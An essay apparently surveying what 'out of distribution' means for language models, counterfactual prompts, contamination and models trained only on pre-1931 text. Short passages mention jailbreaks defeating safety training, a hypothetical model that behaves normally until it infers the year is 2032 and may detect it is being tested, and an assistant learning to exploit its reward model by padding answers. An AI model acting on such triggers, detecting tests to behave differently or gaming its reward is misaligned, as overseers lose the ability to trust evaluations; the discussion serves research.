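The official could try to describe the intervention in the prompt: "By order of the ministry, every patient received the drug, whatever the doctor advised." No sentence like this occurs in the hospital records, so the continuation would depend on the model's inductive bias. The training data of a model trained on the web would include texts about compulsory vaccination, randomised trials and treatments that doctors abandoned after a trial went badly. The model could learn from these that results under random or compulsory treatment often differ from results in ordinary practice. Whether it applied this knowledge to a new drug would depend on how it generalised.

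An assistant produced by post-training can instead write out the calculation if the user describes how resistance, hypertension and the drug interact and asks for the effect of treating everyone. The result is only as reliable as the causal information the user supplied.

### Whether a prompt can reach another world

Some readers of "Simulators" wondered whether a model could produce documents from worlds that do not exist, such as a research article from a future in which scientists had worked undisturbed for decades. This led to an online dispute about whether any prompt can make a model produce such a document.

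The sceptic in this exchange argued that prompting alone cannot query a counterfactual world. People in our world wrote every text in the training data. If a user asks for an article from a safer world in 2050, a good predictor will produce what someone in our world would write when imagining such an article, but the user wants what an author in that safer world would write. Texts from that world have a prior probability of zero, so by Bayes' rule their probability stays at zero however well the prompt describes them.

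A defender replied that the training data already contain many texts set in other worlds. Novels describe events that never happened, old books describe a world that has since changed, and mistaken writers describe a world that never existed. Models learn enough patterns from these texts to continue a wide variety of prompts plausibly. Better prompts and larger models should help, and the user could ask for something less remote, such as an article by a researcher who has spent 30 years in a stable environment that supports research. On this view, the main task is to get the model to treat the prompt as a genuine article rather than fiction, and enough work on the prompt should come close to achieving this.

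The sceptic rejected this last point but conceded that a model trained on articles from many years could plausibly learn how articles change over time and extend the trend to 2050. The sceptic's real concern was with features that never vary in the data. For example, if advanced AI is going to take over our world, then every training text comes from a world where that is true, and the model has no examples from which to learn how writing would differ in a world where it is not. The sceptic allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment. But anyone able to write that program would already have solved the problem without the language model.

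Some of the defender's examples help more than others. A novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo contains only its author's guesses about what would have followed. Old books are better evidence because their authors lived in other circumstances. A physicist who wrote about the ether in 1880 believed in it, and a model can learn from such texts how people who hold that belief reason. But these circumstances did occur, so old books extend the range of situations in the data without adding any that never happened.

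The sceptic's point about variation helps in judging particular prompts. British governments received news of French victories many times in the two decades before Waterloo, so the records show how London reacted to them. A prompt about the cabinet in October 1815 after a defeat at Waterloo is therefore partly a new combination of familiar elements, which is easier for models than unfamiliar elements, according to the previous section. The combination is still unusual, since no earlier cabinet had seen Napoleon return from exile and win. A model would do better on this prompt than on one about a world with no precedent, but how much better is uncertain.

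However, variation in the data is not enough by itself, as the drug example shows. The defender's example was a researcher with 30 years in a supportive environment, and support does vary between real researchers. But universities and funders tend to support people who already do good work, so articles by well-supported researchers are better partly because of who the researchers are. A prompt that mentions the support will draw on this association, while the user may want to know what support would do for an average researcher.

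Larger models may not settle the dispute in the defender's favour. A larger model knows more about the world, which should make its account of an imagined world more plausible. But a better predictor is also better at recognising fiction, and nearly every training document dated in the distant future is fiction or speculation. The sceptic's argument applies most strictly to a perfect predictor of the training distribution. Real models are imperfect predictors, and their response to a prompt unlike anything in training depends on inductive bias, which the argument does not address. The exchange included no experiments, so it does not show how existing models interpret such prompts.

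Even a model that knew the right causal rule would need to work out what happened in the particular case. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, discuss systems that could simulate how a road accident would have gone if something had been different. Such a system would use evidence such as camera footage and witness reports to reconstruct the accident, including facts that nobody recorded, such as the car's speed. It would then change one fact, for example lowering the speed from 40 miles per hour to 25, and simulate the result. When they wrote in 2023, no single AI system did all of this.

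A question such as "Would the accident have happened if the driver had not been speeding?" leaves several choices open. The car could travel exactly at the speed limit or well below it, and it could slow down just before the crash or much earlier. Kirfel and colleagues suggest making the smallest change that satisfies the question, choosing the most normal alternative, or simulating several versions and reporting the range of outcomes.

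The Waterloo prompt leaves even more open. Napoleon might have won because the Prussian army arrived too late to help Wellington, or because he had already destroyed it at Ligny two days earlier. Britain would still have a large ally in the field in the first case but not in the second. A model that continues the prompt has to settle on one version, explicitly or not. Sampling many continuations would produce a range of versions, but a good predictor of text would weight them by how often writers have imagined each one. Writers may prefer versions that make a better story to versions that were more likely to happen.

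## What "out of distribution" could mean for a language model

The phrase "out of distribution" comes from work on simpler models, where its meaning is clear. A classifier trained to sort photographs of dogs by breed cannot give a right answer for a photograph of a cat, because it can only answer with a breed of dog. Similarly, measurements at positive values of $x$ don't determine the right curve at negative values. If every measurement lies on the line $y = x$, the rules $y = x$ and $y = |x|$ both fit perfectly, but at $x = -3$ the first gives −3 and the second gives 3. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that no method using only the training data can guarantee a low error where the training distribution has zero probability and nothing restricts the right answers.

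In both examples, anyone can state where the training data end and check whether a new case lies beyond that point. In an online discussion, one writer on AI safety asked what the equivalent would be for a language model. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, so users normally cannot show it an unfamiliar token, only unfamiliar combinations of tokens. The writer invented a "fnurzle", a round, pink, noisy, sparkly, corrugated glass object, and asked a model what would happen if someone dropped one in a living room. The model replied that it would probably shatter and the pieces might scatter. The writer thought that a prompt repeating the word "transom" 1,700 times might be out of distribution, as might the nonsense strings that attackers use to make models misbehave, but doubted whether ordinary language ever is.

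### Text that never occurred in training

The simplest definition would call any prompt missing from the training data out of distribution. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training data contain at most about 15 trillion of these strings. Most of the 10⁹⁴ are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for the training data to include. If a writer had only ten reasonable choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings, and the training data could include at most about one in 6.7 million of them.

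Almost every long prompt is therefore new, and models handle most of them. The definition would also count new examples from the training distribution as out of distribution, which is a mistake because the training set is only a sample from that distribution.

### Zero probability and low probability

A stricter definition counts a case as out of distribution only if it is outside the support, the set of cases that have more than zero probability under the training distribution. A photograph of a cat is outside the support of a distribution of dog photographs. It is hard to name any text that is outside the support of the web, where people post typing errors, invented languages, spam that repeats one word, and the output of broken programs. A finite training set also cannot show that a string is outside the support, because a string missing from 15 trillion tokens may have zero probability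 or just a very low one.

Replacing "zero" with "low" makes the definition easier to apply, but probability is a poor measure of strangeness, partly because longer texts have lower probabilities. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) treated IMDB film reviews as familiar text and tried to detect texts from another collection, SST-2. An IMDB review is a full paragraph, while an SST-2 text is one or two sentences long. Total probability ranked the two collections in almost exactly the wrong order, because the short unfamiliar texts had higher probabilities than the long familiar ones.

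Averaging the loss over tokens removes the effect of length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used this average to tell unfamiliar texts from IMDB reviews. A threshold set to catch 95% of the SST-2 texts wrongly rejected 17% of the IMDB reviews, and one set to catch 95% of Yelp reviews wrongly rejected 70%.

The average has a different weakness, which is that very strange text can have a low average loss. Suppose that ordinary text has an average loss of 2 per token, so that 1,700 tokens have a total loss of 3,400. In the prompt that repeats "transom", suppose that the first 100 repetitions have a loss of 2 each and that each later one has a probability of 0.99, since a text that has repeated a word 100 times will probably repeat it again. The total loss for 1,700 tokens is then about 216, so this prompt, the strangest in the discussion, is vastly more probable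 than any particular ordinary page of the same length.

A forum post titled *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* makes the same point with dice. Suppose a die is loaded so that six comes up with probability 0.2 and each other number with probability 0.16. The most probable sequence of 100 throws is 100 sixes, which is about 57 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 20 sixes. Yet anyone who saw 100 sixes would suspect a different die. Sequences with about 20 sixes are each less probable, but there are so many of them that nearly every real series of 100 throws has between 8 and 32 sixes. The post defines a data point as out of distribution when it does not come from "the distribution you had in mind".

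On this view, the question is whether another source explains the data better. If one die in a million always lands on six and the rest are fair, then after 100 sixes in a row the odds are about 10⁷² to 1 that the die is one that always lands on six. In *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that comparing sources this way, with a likelihood ratio, is the principled way to detect unfamiliar data, and note that looking for low probability alone has failed with deep networks. But someone has to specify the other source a strange text might have come from, such as a broken keyboard or an attacker's program.

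### Distance from the training data

Some definitions use distance instead of probability. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun discussed one in 2021 that uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. In the earlier steel ball example, a 5 cm ball at 2.5 metres per second is inside the hull because it is halfway between a 4 cm ball at 4 metres per second and a 6 cm ball at 1 metre per second. No ball wider than 4 cm went that fast in the videos, so a case can be inside the hull even if the data contain nothing similar.

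When each case has many measurements, almost no new case falls inside the hull. A new case can be a weighted average of training examples only if at least one example lies at least as far out in the new case's direction. If each case consists of 100 independent measurements that follow a bell curve, the probability that a given example does this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even with a billion examples, a new case from exactly the same distribution has at most a 1 in 20 million chance of being inside the hull. Real measurements are correlated, which makes the effective number smaller. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so this definition would probably put almost every prompt out of distribution.

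Researchers can instead measure how unusual the activity inside a model is. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They expected an unfamiliar text to need more features or to leave more of the activity unexplained. Because it is hard to define truly out-of-distribution data for a model trained on huge, varied data, they first built a small setting in which they knew what the training data lacked.

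They trained a model with 25 million parameters on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. Each token was a single character, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. They then added one typo each to a growing share of the words in new stories. The number of active features rose almost linearly with that share, and stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features on average than clean ones.

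Suresh and colleagues combined their two signs of unfamiliarity in a single score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity for a token and $Dz$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so the first term is the part the reconstruction misses, divided by its typical size $s$. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in the autoencoder's training data, so rare features add more to the score than common ones. Fine-tuning the small model on the highest-scoring 30% of texts gave a validation loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring 10%.

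The same typos also lowered larger models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in only 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typos.

These larger models learned from text with many typos, so "out of distribution" applies to them less clearly than to the small model. An exam question with typos is better described as a rare combination of familiar things. A typo can also remove information that the reader needs, which would lower accuracy even for a model that had seen many typos. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on chatbot conversations, so its scores measure how much a prompt differs from those conversations, which may be very different from Llama's own training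 data.

A more general objection to using a model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar inputs is that the model may not have learned features that distinguish them from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify other images. It learned features that separate cats from dogs, and these may not separate either from anything else.

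A case can also be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested this with a function that stays between −1 and 1 and repeats whenever $x^2 + y^2$ grows by $2\pi$. The training data covered 0.61 of one period, and the test points were further from the origin. A method that searched for a formula found one with the right period without being given it. For 56.3% of the test points, shifting $x^2 + y^2$ by whole periods gives a value in the training range, and the formula's error on these points was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Six neural networks had an error of 4.43 on the same points, and the disagreement between them, a common warning sign, was only about a quarter of that error. A detector based on distance to the nearest training point rejected all of these points. The result still depends on having found the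 right formula, since other formulas could fit less than one period equally well.

### New inputs and new answers

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, defines out of distribution as any difference between the training and test distributions and separates two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass might receive one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In what the survey calls semantic or concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes.

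Zhao's monograph gives a classical theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that separates the two. For a classifier $h$ that chooses between two answers,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_S, P_T) + \lambda^*$$

where $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on the training distribution and the new one. The term $d$ measures how different the inputs are, as far as classifiers of this type can detect. The term $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error that any one classifier of this type can have on the two distributions together, and it is large when they require different answers to the same inputs.

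The hospital records in the previous section are an extreme case. After "The patient took the drug. The patient", the right probability of survival was 74% for the records and 25% for an official who planned to treat everyone. The words are identical, so $d$ is zero. A classifier that always predicts survival is wrong 26% of the time on the records and 75% of the time under the official's plan, and one that always predicts death is wrong 74% and 25% of the time. Each pair of error rates adds up to about 1, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.99 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. No method that examines only the prompt could detect the problem.

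Language models blur the distinction because their instructions are part of the input. An image classifier's task is fixed by its training, but a user can switch a language model from translating a sentence to counting its letters by changing the prompt. Zhao suggests treating a prompt with examples as a tiny dataset from the new distribution, from which the model can infer the local rule. Similarly, the prompt in the fnurzle question supplies a definition that the training data lack. But ambiguous or unrepresentative examples can mislead the model.

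The right answer to the same prompt changes mainly when the world changes or when the user wants something other than a likely continuation. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the date, which the prompt may omit.

### Failure as the definition

In practice, people often call a prompt out of distribution because a model got it wrong. One commenter, replying to the writer who invented the fnurzle, proposed defining the term as unusual inputs that may lead to unreasonable outputs. The commenter's example was a thought experiment in which a person could defuse a nuclear bomb in Manhattan in time only by shouting a racial slur. GPT-3.5 answered that the person should let the bomb go off. GPT-4 was less likely to give a decision, but when pressed it also tended to reject the slur. The commenter argued that since the model's answers are reasonable in most normal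 circumstances, this case must be out of distribution.

That argument is circular. If failure is what makes a case out of distribution, then the claim that models fail out of distribution is true by definition and explains nothing. The same case can also be out of distribution for one model but not for another with similar training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists distribution shift as a cause of errors, with the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which it says may be unlikely in the training data. It suggests that distribution shift might also explain why some models miscount the letters in a word, but that poor models may be the greater factor, since reasoning models count correctly.

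People may also relabel a problem as within distribution after a model solves it. In another online exchange, a commenter who saw out-of-distribution reasoning as the main weakness of language models agreed that the models' solutions to open mathematical problems were within distribution, because most new results build on existing knowledge. This may be true, but unless people say beforehand which problems are outside the distribution, no success could count against the claim that models fail there.

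Some researchers deliberately define "out of distribution" by failure. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work on detectors has moved from finding new categories to finding errors, so that any input the classifier gets wrong counts as out of distribution. This definition makes sense for a safety device meant to prevent mistakes, but it does not help explain why the mistakes happen.

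*OODBench* takes an intermediate position. It concerns vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Lin and colleagues argue that "out of distribution" cannot mean "from a new category" for these models, because their training data come from the open world, nobody can list all the categories in the data, and developers rarely release them. They instead ask whether a model's training is likely to have covered an object well. They count an object as poorly covered if it has little connection to the main subject of a picture, such as a spoon at the edge of a photograph of a dog, or if it has an unusual form, such as a bicycle crushed in an accident.

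To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used models that score how well a description matches an image. In theory, the score rises with

$$\log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

which measures how much more often the image $x$ and the description $c$ occur together than they would by chance. They treated an object with an unusually poor score as out of distribution. If several scoring models agreed, they classed the case as hard, and if the models disagreed, as simple. After people had checked the selection, the benchmark contained about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Ten leading vision-language models did worse on these than on ordinary cases, even though the categories were common.

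This is less circular than using a model's own errors, because other models selected the cases. But an object in the background is often small or partly hidden, so it would be harder to identify even if it had appeared often in training. Lin and colleagues also report negligible overlap between the selected data and the training data of open models. That makes memorisation unlikely, but does not distinguish unfamiliar objects from objects that are hard to see.

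### Six cases compared

The table applies each definition to six cases. The typo case concerns the small model that trained without typos and was then given stories with typos added. The other five cases concern a large model trained on the web. Some of the entries for typos, fnurzles and moral dilemmas come from tests, and all the other entries in the table are judgements.

| Definition | Fnurzle | One word 1,700 times | Typos | Extreme moral dilemma | Next year's events | Proof of an open problem |
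|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training set | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the support | No | No | Almost | No | Depends on what counts as a case | No |
| Low probability per token | Slightly | No, very high | Yes | No | For new names and facts | Perhaps at the key step |
| Outside the convex hull | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
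| Inputs or answers changed | Inputs | Inputs | Inputs | Inputs | Both | Inputs |
| Unusual internal activity | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Model fails | No | No clear right answer | Yes, in larger models | Yes, in GPT-3.5 | Often | Usually |

Almost everything is out of distribution if the term means being absent from the training set or lying outside its convex hull, so these two definitions do not help distinguish cases. The other definitions classify the same text differently. Almost every definition counts text with typos as out of distribution, though people read it easily. Very few count a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades, because it consists of ordinary mathematical sentences and each step may follow a familiar rule.

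The proof is difficult mainly because the right steps are hard to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists computational hardness as a cause of errors separately from distribution shift. The first section's prompt asking for the prime factors of a large number is an even clearer example, because a model could train on thousands of such prompts and still fail on the next one. Success or failure on an open problem is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model can leave its training distribution.

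Whether next year's events are inside the support depends on what counts as a case. If a case is just a string of words, a report of an event next year is inside the support, since someone could already have written it as a forecast or a story. If a case also includes the fact that someone wrote the report next year about something that had happened, it has zero probability in data that stop this year. The sceptic in the previous section relied on the same distinction to argue that no prompt can reach a text from another world.

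Changing the date on an old text does not produce a case of this kind. The talk *Low probability estimation* discusses how to test a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. In its example, testers try to make the model reach this conclusion by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent system would probably notice that the contents did not fit the new dates and infer that it was being tested. Real articles from 2032 would differ from today's in thousands of consistent ways. Researchers can imitate the problem more closely by training a model only on text from before some past date.

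### Post-training and agents

Each of these definitions compares a prompt with a reference distribution, and assistants are trained on more than one. Randall, a commenter in an online discussion, argued that any prompt to GPT-5 is out of distribution because most of GPT-5's training data are not prompts to GPT models and none are prompts to GPT-5. This is largely true of the web pages used in pretraining, but less so of the instruction dialogues and trial responses used in post-training, which resemble a user's conversation much more closely.

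Training on rewards changes the reference distribution in a way that researchers can calculate for an ideal case. A common method rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference policy. Zhao's monograph derives the best possible result for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

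Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This training cannot extend the support, because a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. But it can make responses that are extremely rare from the base model common from the assistant. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a billion, and the response's reward is $20\beta$ higher than that of every other response. Training multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which raises its probability to about one third.

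The reward model may then be the part that goes out of distribution. Developers usually train it on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, but as training changes the assistant, the assistant produces responses unlike the ones people compared. In one of Zhao's examples, people prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the assistant learns to write needlessly long answers.

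Whether the moral dilemma is out of distribution also depends on the reference distribution. Philosophy books and websites contain many thought experiments in which someone must do a small wrong to prevent a disaster, so the prompt is not especially unusual relative to the pretraining data. The commenter who described it thought the error probably came from post-training and was absent from the base model. Post-training presumably included many examples of refusing to use slurs and few in which a slur would save a city. If so, the model wrongly extended the refusals it learned in post-training to this case.

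Conversely, a prompt may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in fine-tuning. An online post, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, suggests that such a prompt may cause a model to drop the habits it learned in fine-tuning and return to those from pretraining. The post offers this speculation as one way that jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, might work. Suresh and colleagues found that successful jailbreak prompts do produce unusual internal activity.

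Agents carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Their reference distribution is harder to specify because most of their input comes from the results of their own earlier actions. One wrong command can leave files in a state that no programmer would have produced, and the agent must continue from there. The taxi models in an earlier section failed in a similar way after forced detours, even though every street was in their training data. NVIDIA's extra training on code repositories and build logs makes normal software work more familiar to a model, but records of normal work may contain few of the states that an agent's own mistakes create.

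Users also adapt to a system once they have it, and developers may train the next version on the resulting conversations, so a test before release samples from a distribution that the release will change. Zhao concludes that checking such a system's robustness is more like monitoring a changing process than certifying a fixed classifier.

### Naming the shift

Farquhar and Gal argue in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that the term's ambiguity is risky because people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when their results hold only in limited cases. They distinguish four meaningful types, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provide a template for stating which shift a study considers.

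*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tested out-of-distribution detectors on many kinds of unfamiliar input and found that they reliably caught only the kinds their designers had planned for. A detector that works well on new categories may miss a familiar category in an unfamiliar form, so one good result doesn't show that a system can detect out-of-distribution inputs in general.

For a language model, a full description of the shift would include the reference data, how the prompts differ from them, and whether the right answers or the method of scoring also changed. Zhao treats a benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, any of which may differ from a model's actual use. The claim that "Llama 3.1 8B loses 16 percentage points on MMLU when 5% of the words in the questions contain a typo" is precise enough for others to check, while "Llama fails out of distribution"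 doesn't specify which failures to expect. The experiments in earlier sections that gave the clearest results, such as the one that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data, all specified what was missing.

There are two objections to dropping the general term. Developers cannot name every shift in advance, and the ones they miss may be the most dangerous. They need a word for the possibility that a system will meet something its training did not prepare it for, even if no test can cover all of that possibility. The replacement terms are also used inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and answers, Lin and colleagues use it for new categories that do not overlap with the old ones, and Zhao uses it when the task stays the same but something hidden, such as the instruction or the mechanism, changes.

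"Out of distribution" is therefore useful as a warning but too vague for reporting a result. Researchers who know the training data well enough can instead describe what changed. Outsiders often cannot do this for commercial models, because the developers do not publish the data. In those cases, it is more accurate to say that the shift is unknown than to call a prompt out of distribution because the model answered it incorrectly.

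Naming the shift also separates two prompts that people often describe the same way. A question about next year's events concerns a time after the model's training data ends, and anyone can check the answer once the year is over. The prompt about the London cabinet after Napoleon's victory uses familiar words but asks what the ministers would have done, so no later record can be used to check the answer.

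## Tests with the answer kept out of the training data

A correct answer that the training data could not have supplied would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond that data. Anyone can test for this by asking a model about next year's events and waiting to check its answers. Most tests instead use questions whose answers people already know, and those answers may be in the training data of a model trained on much of the web.

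### How contamination weakens a benchmark

Contamination means that the training data contains test questions, answers or later knowledge that someone meant to keep out. It usually happens without cheating, when researchers publish a test, other people post the questions with worked solutions on forums, and a crawler collects those pages for the next model.

Suppose a model can work out 30% of the questions on a test, and its training data contained the answers to 40% of the test questions. If it reproduces all of those answers from memory and works out 30% of the rest, it scores 58%. The score doesn't show which points came from memory. Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from their data, but the same problem may remain in other words or another language.

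This problem is worse for historical questions, because the answer affects so much of what people wrote afterwards. A model trained on modern text can't fairly estimate how likely a second world war looked in 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove the influence of later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told to stop at 1930 might not mention the war but still overestimate the chance that Germany would rearm.

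Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers test models on a recent discovery the models should not yet know about, a modern equivalent of special relativity. The test stops working once a model has been trained on reports of the discovery. Discoveries also tend to build on published hints, so someone has to judge how much of the answer was already in print. Researchers can instead change a familiar question so that the memorised answer is wrong, or control the training data from the start.

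### Altered rules and rare versions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption in each. For example, they switched two-digit addition from base 10 to base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so 46 + 35 is 82 instead of 81. The procedure is the same except for when to carry, so a model that had learned addition as a general procedure should do well in both bases. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9.

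The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the altered condition. The models did better than chance on most altered tasks, so they were not only reciting memorized answers. But they did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Frequency in the training data explains that ordering better than difficulty does.

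*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of frequency using shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". Undoing either takes the same work, but people often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and GPT-4 decoded it far more accurately than rarer shifts. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

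A cipher has one right answer, so the probability of the hidden sentence should not affect how well a model decodes it. But when a model is unsure of some letters, Bayes' rule favours the candidate sentence that people write more often. Favouring the more common sentence is sensible when predicting text, but it is a poor way to follow a rule.

These figures are for models from 2023, and later ones do much better. The same group found a smaller gap in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

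Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, adapted a test of common sense in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. They kept only passages about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had a modern model rewrite passages from this set in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". They tested modern models and models trained only on old text.

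| Model | Latest training text | Modern wording (%) | 1800s wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Rewriting lowered the scores of the modern models and raised those of the old-text models, although the change for talkie was too small to be statistically significant. If the new passages had been harder, all the models should have done worse. Each model did better on the same kind of problem when it was written in the kind of prose the model had trained on, and Qwen3-4B scored 12 points lower when only the style changed. It is a small model, and larger ones may lose less.

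Altered tasks are also limited as tests of new ideas. Number bases, ciphers and Victorian prose are all in a web-trained model's training data, so success on an altered version shows that the model can recombine familiar things. To go further, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This makes recitation harder, but the solutions are still in the data, and a model may recognise a famous idea described in other terms.

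### A model trained on text from before 1931

Some researchers have kept the answers out by training only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was the largest of this kind as of April 2026. It was trained from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. All of the text was published before 1931, because works from that period have entered the public domain in the United States.

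The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Comparing the two models lets them separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

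Their most direct test of generalisation used Python, a programming language from 1991. They gave each model some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on web text, because the web contains a lot of code. But the models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily with size.

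Every correct solution was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. Levine and colleagues highlight a case in which the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. They suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions, but add that the ability is a long way from notable.

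The scoring makes it hard to tell how much the model understood, because a model that makes the right one-character change in only 3% of its attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The request to "decode" is in plain English, and people used ciphers long before 1930, so the idea of undoing a shift was available in the old text. The unfamiliar part was expressing it in Python, and the example nearly showed how to do that. The result is a very simple recombination, though of things that were unusually far apart.

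### Surprise at later events

Old-text models also allow researchers to measure how unexpected real events were. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and computed how surprising it found each one. The measure is the log loss from the first section, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total log loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

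An 80-byte description with a total loss of 83 scores about 1.5. The average score rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using models with different training cutoffs. Each model's scores rose around its own cutoff date, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed nearly flat, so later events are not harder to describe in general. The comparison does not separate unexpected events from unfamiliar words, though. The vocabulary in a sentence about a satellite launch adds bits to the score of a model trained on old text, even if the model assigns spaceflight a reasonable probability. Researchers could test foresight more directly by comparing a model's scores for a true description and a false one that uses the same names and words.

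Talkie's own forecasts can be outdated even by the standards of 1930, when its training data ends. The news site The Decoder reports that when someone asked the model to describe 2026, it predicted a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railways, and steamships that travel between London and New York in ten days. Liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days in the 1920s. The 1930 cutoff does not make the model write like someone living in 1930, because most of the text before the cutoff is much older. When a prompt gives no sign of who is writing, the model draws on text from all periods in its training data.

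When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie's answer was no, on the grounds that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. Its output also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and listed China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. One conversation is little evidence of the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, and many writers of the 1920s held both opinions.

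### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues describe old-text models as free of contamination by construction, but list several leaks. An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books often carry later introductions and footnotes, and catalogues give wrong dates. The researchers trained a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some.

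Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a training data cutoff of 1913. The model produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library records for its main source sometimes dated a journal by its first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter.

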